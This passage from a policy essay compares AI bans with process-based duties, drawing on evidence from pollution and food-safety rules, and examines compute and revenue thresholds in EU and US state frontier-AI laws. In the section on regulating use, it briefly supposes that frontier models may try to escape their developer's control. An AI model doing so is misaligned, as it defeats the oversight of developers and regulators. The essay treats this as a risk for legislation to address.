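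They also model the firm's incentives. Suppose a firm thinks that studying its own process has a 10 percent chance of revealing a change that would save it $1 million. The study is worth

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now suppose a regulator makes firms fix whatever hazards they find, and the study also has a 10 percent chance of revealing a hazard that would cost $2 million to fix. The study is now worth

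(0.1 × $1,000,000) − (0.1 × $2,000,000) = −$100,000.

The firm would rather not look for hazards, even if looking were free. A law that only makes firms fix the hazards they know about can therefore leave them knowing less than they would with no law. The recklessness standard in S. 5493 gives AI developers the same incentive not to look.

The remedy is to penalise firms for failing to look for hazards. If the study costs $50,000, the firm loses $150,000 on average by carrying it out, so the expected penalty for skipping it has to be larger than that. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch one in ten firms that skip the study, the fine has to exceed $1.5 million. For a frontier developer, a hazard discovered late in training might mean a delay costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so a statute with fines of $1 million would need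 other ways to persuade developers to look.

Whether a law must also force firms to carry out their plans depends on whether the firms themselves benefit from doing so. Massachusetts requires factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't make them follow the plan. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Buying less solvent saves money, so a factory that has found a way to do it has its own reason to follow through. In food processing, however, it is hard to trace an illness back to one plant, so a plant with poor safety practices often avoids the consequences. American food rules require both a plan and proof that the plant follows it.

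Frontier AI is closer to the food industry, because an extra month of testing costs the developer a month of revenue, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. A regulator would therefore have to check both the developer's planning and whether it carries out its plans, which Coglianese and Lazer consider the most demanding case.

### Leashes for AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this theory to AI. They favor rules that make a company keep watching its system and managing the risks it finds. They compare such rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore but needs a person holding the other end. A guardrail is a fixed barrier along a known road, and they think AI travels along too many roads, which change too often, for anyone to know where to put the barriers.

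Their main reason is that a rule has to cover a fairly stable class of things with known problems, but AI systems differ in their design, training data and use, and even one general-purpose model can cause many unrelated kinds of harm. A fixed rule can also backfire. For example, a regulator who wanted to prevent racial discrimination might forbid developers to use race as a variable. The model could still discriminate through postcodes, and the developer might find it harder to detect the problem.

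Coglianese and Crum also discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never settled on a classification, and the human driver, who was supposed to take over if needed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that if the law had required an outside reviewer to comment on the company's plan, the reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. They may be right, but the need for that testing is easier to see after the accident.

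They leave three matters for legislators to settle:

- **When to require a leash.** As a starting point, they ask whether the law would regulate a person doing the same task, and what the worst result of using AI could be. A film recommender might lose customers, whereas a delivery robot could run somebody over. They also want the comparison to include the mistakes people already make.
- **How strong it should be.** A system with a record of leaking private information would need closer monitoring. In some cases the regulator might have to approve the company's plan.
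- **Who holds it.** Staff must oversee the system, and regulators or outside auditors must oversee the staff. Without that, Coglianese and Crum expect some companies to go through the motions.

They would also keep some fixed rules where a problem is well understood. A law could require a chatbot to give a crisis line's details when a user asks how to self-harm. An AI braking system could be required to pass the same performance test as other brakes.

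The framework's question about the worst possible result works well for a film recommender but badly for a frontier model. Some experts would answer human extinction and others would call that fantasy, so the legislature would again be arguing about what the model might become. The framework is therefore more useful for deciding what to require of developers than for deciding which developers to cover.

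### Twelve months under two statutes

Suppose a company called Fenmoor spends a year building a new frontier model. One possible law makes it a crime to build AI that exceeds human ability at most mental tasks. It gives the authorities ordinary powers to investigate and prosecute, but no inspectors. Another requires developers to file a risk plan before training, test saved versions of the model during training, and pause and report if a result crosses a limit in the plan. They must also let in an outside auditor and report serious incidents. A regulator can inspect records, reject an inadequate plan, and halt work if the company breaks an approved one.

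| Month | What happens at Fenmoor | Under the ban on AGI | Under the law on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff gather data and design the training run | The authorities see nothing, and there is no system to forbid | The regulator reads the risk plan and can send it back |
| 3 | Pre-training starts | They may learn of it from the press, but must predict what the model will become | The regulator knows the run has started and can inspect the logs |
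| 6 | A saved version turns out to be unexpectedly good at finding security flaws | Fenmoor has no duty to test for this or tell anyone | Fenmoor must pause and report, and the regulator can examine the fix before training resumes |
| 8 | Staff start using the model in their own research | They could demand documents if they suspected a crime, then hire experts to argue about "most" tasks | The auditor can check who has access and what safeguards apply |
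| 10 | Fenmoor releases the model | They can try the model like any customer, and prosecute if they can prove it meets the definition | The regulator can compare the release with the test results, and stop it if Fenmoor skipped a required test |
| 12 | A customer uses the model to break into a hospital's network | The break-in is poor evidence of general intelligence | The regulator receives a report and can trace the problem back to month 6 |

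The ban may have its greatest effect before any of the events in the table, because Fenmoor's directors might decide never to start building the model if they could go to prison for it. The law on steps does not deter them in this way, and someone who thinks the model should not exist would consider this the law's main defect.

The law on steps also has a gap, which appears in the later months. Suppose Fenmoor fixed the problem in month 6, passed every test in its plan and released the model on schedule, and the customer then found a way around the fix. Fenmoor may have broken no rule. The regulator had watched throughout, but could have stopped the release only if the statute also let it refuse one when the developer had followed its plan but the remaining risk was too high. Regulating steps doesn't automatically include that power, so legislators have to add it.

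A ban could also borrow from the other statute by placing inspectors inside Fenmoor from the first month, as the department in S. 5493 might. The authorities would then see almost everything the other regulator saw. But Fenmoor would have to keep records, run tests and admit the inspectors, so the ban would depend on duties attached to the steps of development.

### Pollution planning in fourteen states

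Fourteen American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals during the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this as a natural experiment, following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to test whether those in the fourteen states had larger changes in their toxic releases than plants elsewhere. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal programme that makes large plants publish their releases each year.

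States that pass such laws may also have greener voters or stricter rules of other kinds, so a simple comparison could mislead. Her analysis therefore accounted for residents' environmental preferences, other regulation, the characteristics of plants and their owners, and changes over time unrelated to the laws. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by 30 percent more than other plants, according to Stavins and Miller in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the research grant that covered her work. They were also much more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

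This is probably the best evidence that making firms plan can change what they do. It is much stronger than a simple before-and-after figure like the one from Massachusetts, which credited its law with part of a 41 percent fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999. Many other New England states without comparable laws also did better than the national average on emissions.

Bennear's result has weaknesses too. The states required plants to file public progress reports as well as plans, so embarrassment may account for some of the improvement. Stavins and Miller themselves suggest that the reports helped because people could compare plants. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A rise may only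 mean that plants are reporting more honestly.

The reporting thresholds cause another problem, which the same research team studied in Massachusetts. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. Suppose a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in one year. The next year it releases 495 pounds of one, and its use of the other falls just below the threshold. Its reported releases drop from 1,000 pounds to 495, though the true total might still be about 995. The team estimated that such gaps could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Plants in every state faced the federal thresholds, so the estimate doesn't mean that 40 percent of Bennear's effect is false. But if dropping below the threshold also freed a plant from planning, plants in the fourteen states had an extra reason to drop below it.

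AI developers would face similar temptations around any threshold for compute or spending. They would also report their own figures, at least until an auditor checked them.

### Hazard analysis in food

The record in food safety is longer and less encouraging. NASA developed Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) in the 1960s to keep astronauts' food safe, as *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point* recounts. Food companies and regulators later adopted it as an alternative to testing the finished product. Such testing is limited because a laboratory can examine only a few samples, and fresh meat may have to leave the plant before the results come back.

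Under HACCP, a plant lists what could go wrong at every stage, from the arrival of ingredients onwards. It then picks out the points where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. At a plant that cooks chicken, the oven would be one such point. The plant sets a minimum temperature, decides how often to check it, and writes down what staff will do if a batch falls short. They must find the cause, fix it and keep the batch off the market. The plant keeps a record of all this for inspectors.

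The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued HACCP rules for meat and poultry in 1996, and the programme began the following year. The share of samples containing *Salmonella* then fell by about 10 to 60 percent from its earlier level, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven main bacteria that federal health officials track fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report both figures, warn that neither controls for other causes. The USDA had also combined HACCP with direct limits on *Salmonella*, so any real improvement might be due more to the limits than to the plans.

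Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) made a more careful before-and-after comparison in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*. They used Medicare hospital records from 1991 to 2004 for Americans aged 65 and over to model the trend in *Salmonella* cases before and after the new HACCP rules, adjusting for the seasons because food poisoning peaks in warm weather. *Visual Analytics for Epidemiologists* gives a national result for a comparison of this kind. The weekly rate fell by 0.0009 cases per million older people each week, both before and after HACCP. The difference between the two slopes had a p-value of 0.92, so the data showed no sign that the trend had changed.

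This is a serious disappointment for supporters of HACCP, but it doesn't prove that the rules failed. People also catch *Salmonella* from eggs and vegetables, which the meat rules didn't cover, and hospital records leave out people who stayed at home. Comparing slopes could also miss a single sudden drop when the rules arrived, and the researchers had noticed roughly that pattern on their graphs around early 1997. There was no group of similar Americans eating meat from plants without HACCP, so nobody can say what the trend would have been without the rules. A separate study of the HACCP rule for fruit juice, which Coglianese and Crum cite, did find fewer illnesses.

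#### Plans on paper

Another possible explanation is that many plants never did what the rules required. In 2000 and 2001 the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42, the hazard analysis was incomplete. USDA inspectors were present in every plant, but most had trained to judge meat by sight and smell. They could check whether staff followed the plant's safety plan but lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Two of the department's largest inspection offices estimated they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their districts.

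The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees seafood, had fewer resources. Its inspectors visited fish processors once a year and looked at one product line. In about half of cases that line wasn't running that day, so they read the paperwork instead. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply.

Coglianese and Lazer add the more troubling possibility that a firm will leave a hazard out of its plan, especially if fixing it would be expensive. The approach relies on firms to spot hazards that outsiders would miss, so an outsider may not notice the omission.

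### How much carries over to AI

Neither record shows that the benefits keep growing. Bennear's 30 percent compares plants over the whole period, so it can't show by itself whether the gap was still widening at the end or had begun to close. The gap could plausibly have closed, since a factory's first plan is likely to find the cheapest savings. Results also depend on the kind of change. *The impact of pollution prevention* (2015) found that the average project to reduce pollution at its source cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9 to 16 percent in its first year, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. For *Salmonella*, hospital data reaching seven years past the start of HACCP show no faster decline.

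Other kinds of regulation have sometimes fallen short too. Federal technical standards for toxic air pollution produced little or no extra reduction at oil refineries, drug factories and wood furniture plants, according to *Retrospective analyses are hard*. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that emissions fell under 33/50, a voluntary federal programme that asked companies to cut certain toxic chemicals, but that joining the programme didn't explain the fall. That gives some reason to make AI safety plans compulsory. Even so, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) thought the results of management-based strategies were too small and unreliable for them to become society's main approach to environmental protection. Coglianese's caution carries some weight because he has been one of the leading advocates of management-based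 regulation.

AI regulators would have one large advantage over the USDA, which had thousands of plants to watch, because there are far fewer frontier developers. A few dozen experts could read all of those developers' safety plans, although the government would have to hire the experts away from the companies they would inspect.

In most other respects the comparison is less favourable. A developer may not know what its model can do, whereas a factory manager knows what solvent does to a worker's lungs. Developers also rarely save money by delaying a model, as factories often do by cutting waste. Most importantly, pounds of solvent and cases of *Salmonella* can be counted, which is how researchers found that one programme seemed to work and the other perhaps didn't. Nobody can count the disasters that AI safety plans prevent, so until the first rare disaster happens, the public record might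 look the same whether the plans are working or not.

Chemical plant safety might be a closer match, but the evidence that its rules prevent disasters is weak. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began work on rules for managing dangerous chemicals and adopted them in 1992. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997. But half of that period came before the rules, and even the largest claims in those figures are weak evidence of the chance of another Bhopal.

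Moderate evidence supports the missing premise, that careful development makes the result safer, for ordinary harms that happen often enough to measure. For catastrophic harm, the premise rests mostly on common sense.

### Boxes to tick

Reed and colleagues think that rules about process work badly in practice, and take the EU AI Act as their example. Because the Act sets out governance procedures in detail, compliance tends to become box-ticking. A regulator can confirm that a company ran its tests and filed its documents without judging whether the tests or documents were any good. Following the procedures makes AI safer only if the Act's drafters correctly predicted which ones would prevent harm.

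Reed and colleagues also consider the Act too broad, because its requirements are rigid and a procedure that suits credit scoring at a bank may be wrong for moderating content on a social network. They consider it too narrow as well, because it misses risks that its drafters didn't foresee. Deepfakes, for instance, don't fit neatly into the Act's high-risk categories, so the heaviest duties don't apply to many systems that produce them. Microsoft, which sells AI systems that the Act covers, helped fund the research, though Reed and colleagues take responsibility for the views.

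The complaint about deepfakes concerns which systems trigger the heavier duties, so a legislature could fix the problem by changing the categories without changing the duties. The complaint about boxes concerns the duties themselves, and applies most strongly to rules that tell companies exactly which procedures to follow. Reed and colleagues propose something looser, which is very close to management-based regulation. They want companies to share much more information, and think regulators may have to rely on companies to devise their own ways of reducing risk.

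In fact, Coglianese and Crum cite the same Act as a promising example of it, pointing to the requirement that developers of high-risk systems keep identifying and managing risks throughout a system's life. But they also mention a provision that sets a standard for the statistical properties of training data, which they regard as a fixed rule. The Act's critics and admirers have looked at different parts of it.

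Looser rules don't solve the problem, however. Companies treat specified safeguards as a checklist, but if the law asks only for "appropriate" safeguards, an inspector has little to check and can easily be lenient with a company they favor. The meat plants failed under a flexible rule, and reviewers found their hazard analyses incomplete only because they knew enough about food to notice what was missing. A regulator without that knowledge would have seen that the 47 plans existed and passed them all.

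### Licensing what should be forbidden

People who want a ban can object that process-based law officially permits a project that nobody should undertake. A company that files its plan, runs its tests and passes its audit can say that it built superintelligence legally. Casar's complaint about an industry that sets safety rules by its own tolerance for risk also applies, because management-based regulation leaves much of the planning to the company.

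Legislators can partly answer this objection by taking some decisions away from the company. They can set the maximum acceptable risk themselves and let the regulator refuse a training run or a release. The law would then forbid dangerous models until a developer had shown that they were safe enough, much as American law forbids the sale of new drugs until the FDA approves them.

But that reply assumes that some developer could show it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a better safety plan would not help, and the sensible law would prevent anyone from trying to build it. Coglianese and Crum don't really answer this. They liken a complete ban to a roadblock and worry that rigid rules would prevent innovation, but the harms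 they discuss in detail are car crashes, self-harm and discrimination, which society can survive and learn from.

The disagreement is therefore much more about how dangerous superintelligence is than about legal drafting. People who think careful work can reduce the danger to an acceptable level should prefer duties on the steps, while those who think it can't should prefer a ban. A ban would still require many of the same duties to find out whether anyone was breaking it.

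### Burdening research and missing harm

Supporters of laws that regulate how AI is used also object to regulating its development. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who campaigned against California's SB 1047, compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, regulating motors burdens everyone who makes them and does little about bombs. Governor Newsom made a related criticism when he vetoed the bill, saying it did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

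This is persuasive for harms that depend on context. Reed and colleagues note that a developer can document known biases in its training data, but probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The bank can find out much more easily. Paperwork is also a greater burden for a university laboratory than for a company with many lawyers, and a badly drafted law could discourage research that would make AI safer. A legislature can limit that burden by covering only the largest developers.

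The motor is a poor comparison for some frontier models, though, because they can write software and may try to escape their developer's control. A model can do harm during internal deployment, before anyone has sold it, and a law that covers only customers' use would come too late to prevent that harm. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, everyone can get them at once, including people who have no intention of obeying a law about use.

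An experimental recruitment tool at Amazon shows why a legislature might want both kinds of law. The company trained the tool on past applications, most of them from men, and abandoned it after finding that it favoured male candidates. A duty to examine training data could have revealed the imbalance before training began. But a similar tool could favour men even if nothing in its training data raised suspicion. If an employer bought that tool and used it to turn women away, only a law against discriminatory hiring would give those women a claim.

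## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A law that regulates the steps of AI development needs a criterion that separates powerful AI from everything else. A student who builds a small network to recognise birds gathers data, then trains, tests and releases the model, just as OpenAI does, but no legislature wants to audit the student. Choosing the criterion brings back much of the difficulty of defining AGI.

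Deciding what to cover is less difficult when regulating development than when banning superintelligence, because covering a harmless system by mistake does less harm. Under a record-keeping duty, for example, the developer would have to keep some records, rather than possibly going to prison as under a ban. Failing to cover a dangerous model is just as serious, since its developer would have no duties under the rules.

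The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a precise list of those tasks isn't feasible. The Commission instead relies mainly on training compute, which it admits is an imperfect proxy.

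### One model and four thresholds

Developers can estimate training compute, C, with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

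C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Threshold | What it decides | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Whether the EU treats a model as general-purpose | 380 times the threshold |
| 10²⁵ | Whether the EU presumes "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties | 3.8 times the threshold |
| One third of the original model's compute | Whether a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on EU duties | Another company would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
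| 10²⁶ | Whether California, New York and Illinois treat a model as a frontier model | 38 percent of the threshold |

By these tests the model belongs in the EU's strictest class and falls outside all three American laws.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the systemic-risk threshold, for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

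### The European tests

A model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video, but these criteria are only a guide. A system that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ operations, while an unusually versatile model trained using fewer than 10²³ can be.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² operations and raised it after a public consultation. It had noticed that the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. It chose 10²³ as typical of a model with a billion parameters, but the two are only loosely related in its own examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10²² operations and falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million used 1.3 × 10²³ because its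 developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

The systemic-risk class covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Act presumes this of any model above the threshold of 10²⁵ for training compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can then try to show that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. Promising good safeguards doesn't exempt the model, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models, as its *General FAQ* explains.

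The rule for modifiers is meant to spare the many companies that adapt other developers' models. A company counts as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute, and even then its duties cover only the modification. If it can't find out how much compute the original model used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ or of 10²³, depending on the original model's class, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The original developer can't use the rule to escape its own duties, because anything it later does to the model is part of the same model's life cycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

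This produces an odd result for large models. If training the original took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could use 2.9 × 10²⁵ to modify it without becoming a provider, but a company that used half as many to train a new model would face the heaviest duties in the Act. Compute is also a poor measure of a modification's effects, since removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

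### The American tests

The three state laws use almost identical tests. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the law, a foundation model is trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

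Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but only large ones need a safety framework.

The same numbers appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York adds exemptions for academic research at its accredited colleges and for Empire AI, a research consortium. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three states' laws together as a de facto national standard because developers will want to operate in all three.

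New York's RAISE Act originally used a compute test to decide which developers are large. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A later amendment brought the act into line with California's law. Among other changes, it replaced the compute test with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

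#### How many they cover

Outside researchers supply most of the counts, since developers seldom publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, listed 81 models trained with more than 10²³ operations in April 2024, and more than 30 above 10²⁵ in June 2025. Both numbers are certainly higher now. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶.

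The number of companies is much smaller. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers, which is probably close to the number of large frontier developers, though they weren't applying the state tests. New York should soon have an official figure, because large developers must file a disclosure statement there and the state must publish a list of those that have filed.

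### The case against compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using 10²⁶ training operations as a proxy because no research had shown that models above that threshold are especially likely to be dangerous. They don't object to proxies in general, which the law uses constantly. California's vetoed SB 1047 had used the number as a rough way to cover GPT-4's successor, which many people expected to be much bigger.

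A different kind of advance followed in September 2024, the month of the veto, when OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A Microsoft paper, perhaps by accident, put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters. If that is right, its training would have needed about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, more than ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

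These models also perform better with more computing time for each answer, and that computation doesn't count towards a training threshold. A developer could therefore release a model, later give it ten times as much computing time per answer, and have a more capable system with the same training compute. Many small models can also work together on one problem, and it isn't obvious that a hundred of them are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less training.

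Their point about reinforcement learning is weaker against the laws that passed. They expected it to take a growing share of training and to add ability with less compute than pre-training does. But their paper uses "training compute" for the computation done before reinforcement learning, while SB 53, signed nearly three months later, explicitly counts reinforcement learning too. Computation that shifts from pre-training to reinforcement learning therefore still counts toward California's threshold. If reinforcement learning produces more ability per operation, though, models trained with 10²⁶ operations will still become more capable each year.

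#### What counts as training

A developer also has to know which operations to add up. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several unclear cases and warn that states might resolve them differently, so that a model could be covered in one state but not in another. Eleven days after they published, the Commission issued its guidelines, which settle some of these cases for Europe, but the American statutes leave most of them open.

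| Computation | European guidelines | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data for the model | Counts, including samples the developer threw away, unless the data is public | Silent |
| Work lost when a run fails and restarts | Not mentioned, but probably excluded if it added nothing to the model | Silent |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Excluded | Silent |
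| Training a separate model to grade answers | Excluded | Silent |
| Testing the finished model | Excluded | Silent |

The European rules for counting computation are sensible, but a developer near the threshold can use them to stay below it. For example, if the developer publishes its synthetic data, the computation that produced the data no longer counts. The Commission has a good reason for this exception, since nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other text on the internet.

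Two of the cases on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list may soon be common. In one, a model keeps learning from its users, so its training has no clear end and its total could rise for as long as people use it. In the other, a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the second model should be covered because of where its design came from, and how much credit the human researchers would have to deserve for it not to be covered. No enacted law deals with this.

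### Covering the company instead

An entity-based trigger would avoid many of these questions. The $1 billion threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan offer as an illustration applies to a company's research spending in the previous calendar year or its planned spending for the current one. The size of a covered company's individual models doesn't matter, so OpenAI would have had duties concerning o1-mini.

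The duties can also cover dangers that don't come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a very capable agent with no information about biological weapons and a weaker model with a good deal of it, and the two might be dangerous only when used together.

Another advantage is that regulators don't have to decide when a model is new. SB 53 requires a report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" one, and largely leaves developers to define "substantially" in their own frameworks. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its systems, and separately before any decision likely to bring a large increase in ability or risk. The company could then decide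 for itself where one model ends and another begins.

Proponents of a spending trigger expect it to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. They are probably right, but it is also hard to define which spending counts. Their wording depends on which research aims at human-level reasoning, so a company could describe the same project as work on better customer service. They also mention counting only spending on compute, which would make this kind of relabeling much harder.

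An annual spending threshold can treat developers differently depending on whether they buy or rent chips. Suppose one developer buys $3 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years, while another rents similar chips for $1.1 billion a year. The first records $600 million in annual costs and falls below a $1 billion threshold, though both are doing the same work. A statute could fix this by valuing owned chips at what they would cost to rent on the market.

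The state laws mix the two approaches. They cover a company only if it has at least one very large model, and its revenue then determines how much they require of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a mixed test could be a sensible step towards one based on the company alone. But most of SB 53's duties apply to frontier models, so a large developer's smaller models can fall outside them.

### Developers that slip through

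#### Small firms with strong models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the formula takes the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the model outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the compute. It exceeds the EU's lower threshold but no other. DeepSeek put the cost of the training runs at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, so a $1 billion spending test might well have missed the company too. Of the enacted laws, only the EU's could have placed the model in a stricter class, by designating it.

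California's legislators knew about this gap. They wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the same objection applies to their own proposal and admit they have no very good answer. They say a second set of company rules might work if a manageable number of smaller firms held the dangerous models. If hundreds did, governments might have to restrict who could possess such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They also suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

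It still makes sense to start with the largest developers because their models usually reach a dangerous ability first. Their reports can therefore warn the government before cheaper models have the same ability. The warning's usefulness depends on the length of that delay, and a legislature would not have time to do much in five months.

A company can also spend heavily while earning little or no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion within a year of its founding in 2024 without having a product to sell. If such a company trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, the three states would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework. It makes little sense to exempt a company that plans to build superintelligence before it sells anything. A spending test would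 be much more likely to cover it, and legislators could easily cover any company that met either a revenue test or a spending test.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This usually takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch, so developers could use it to build a capable model while staying under a compute threshold.

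Suppose a teacher model has one trillion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts it above every legal threshold. It writes one trillion tokens of worked answers. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because the parameters don't have to be adjusted, so the answers take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A student model with 50 billion parameters then trains on those answers and nine trillion tokens of other text. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating the answers and training the student therefore take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in total, half the EU's upper threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The European Commission expressly excludes the computation that trained the teacher.

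New York tried to close this gap. An early State Senate version of the RAISE Act counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version that Governor Hochul signed covered distilled models only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The 2026 amendment has no distillation clause.

That was a real loss, though the clause would have been hard to enforce. The student model's developer may not know how much compute went into a rival's model, and may deny having used its outputs. The internet also contains so much chatbot text that nearly every new language model learns something from stronger ones. A workable clause could cover developers who deliberately collect a frontier model's answers in bulk, and require them to record where their synthetic data came from.

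#### Foreign developers

The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. New York's law covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. On that wording, a Chinese model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations falls under the law if it runs on a server in Manhattan.

The trigger is therefore broad enough, but a state can't easily collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. The EU has more leverage because it can threaten to keep a product out of a large market. Neither can do much about weights that a foreign developer has already published. Basing coverage on company size instead of compute doesn't help and may make matters worse, because a foreign private company's spending can be even harder for outsiders to check than the size of its model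 is to estimate.

#### Corporate restructuring

A developer might try to avoid being covered by splitting into several smaller companies. The state laws prevent the simplest version of this by adding up the revenue of all companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that labour law and banking regulation already have tests for firms that are separate only in form, and they think evasion would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

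The compute test is harder to apply when related companies split the training. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and hands it to a sister company, which adds 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and is a frontier model. But California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither subsidiary meets that definition alone. New York and Illinois avoid this problem by defining "person" to include a group acting in concert. SB 53 has no such definition, though a court would probably reject so obvious a scheme.

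The revenue test also takes effect after a delay. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in February 2027 doesn't count as a large developer until January 2028, and it may release several models before then.

### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

Rules that use compute as a proxy are becoming what the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, calls misspecified. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, describes rules that rely on a proxy to serve some background purpose. Such a rule is misspecified when the proxy no longer serves that purpose, because of careless drafting or because the technology changed. The idea comes from machine learning, where a system can score well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted.

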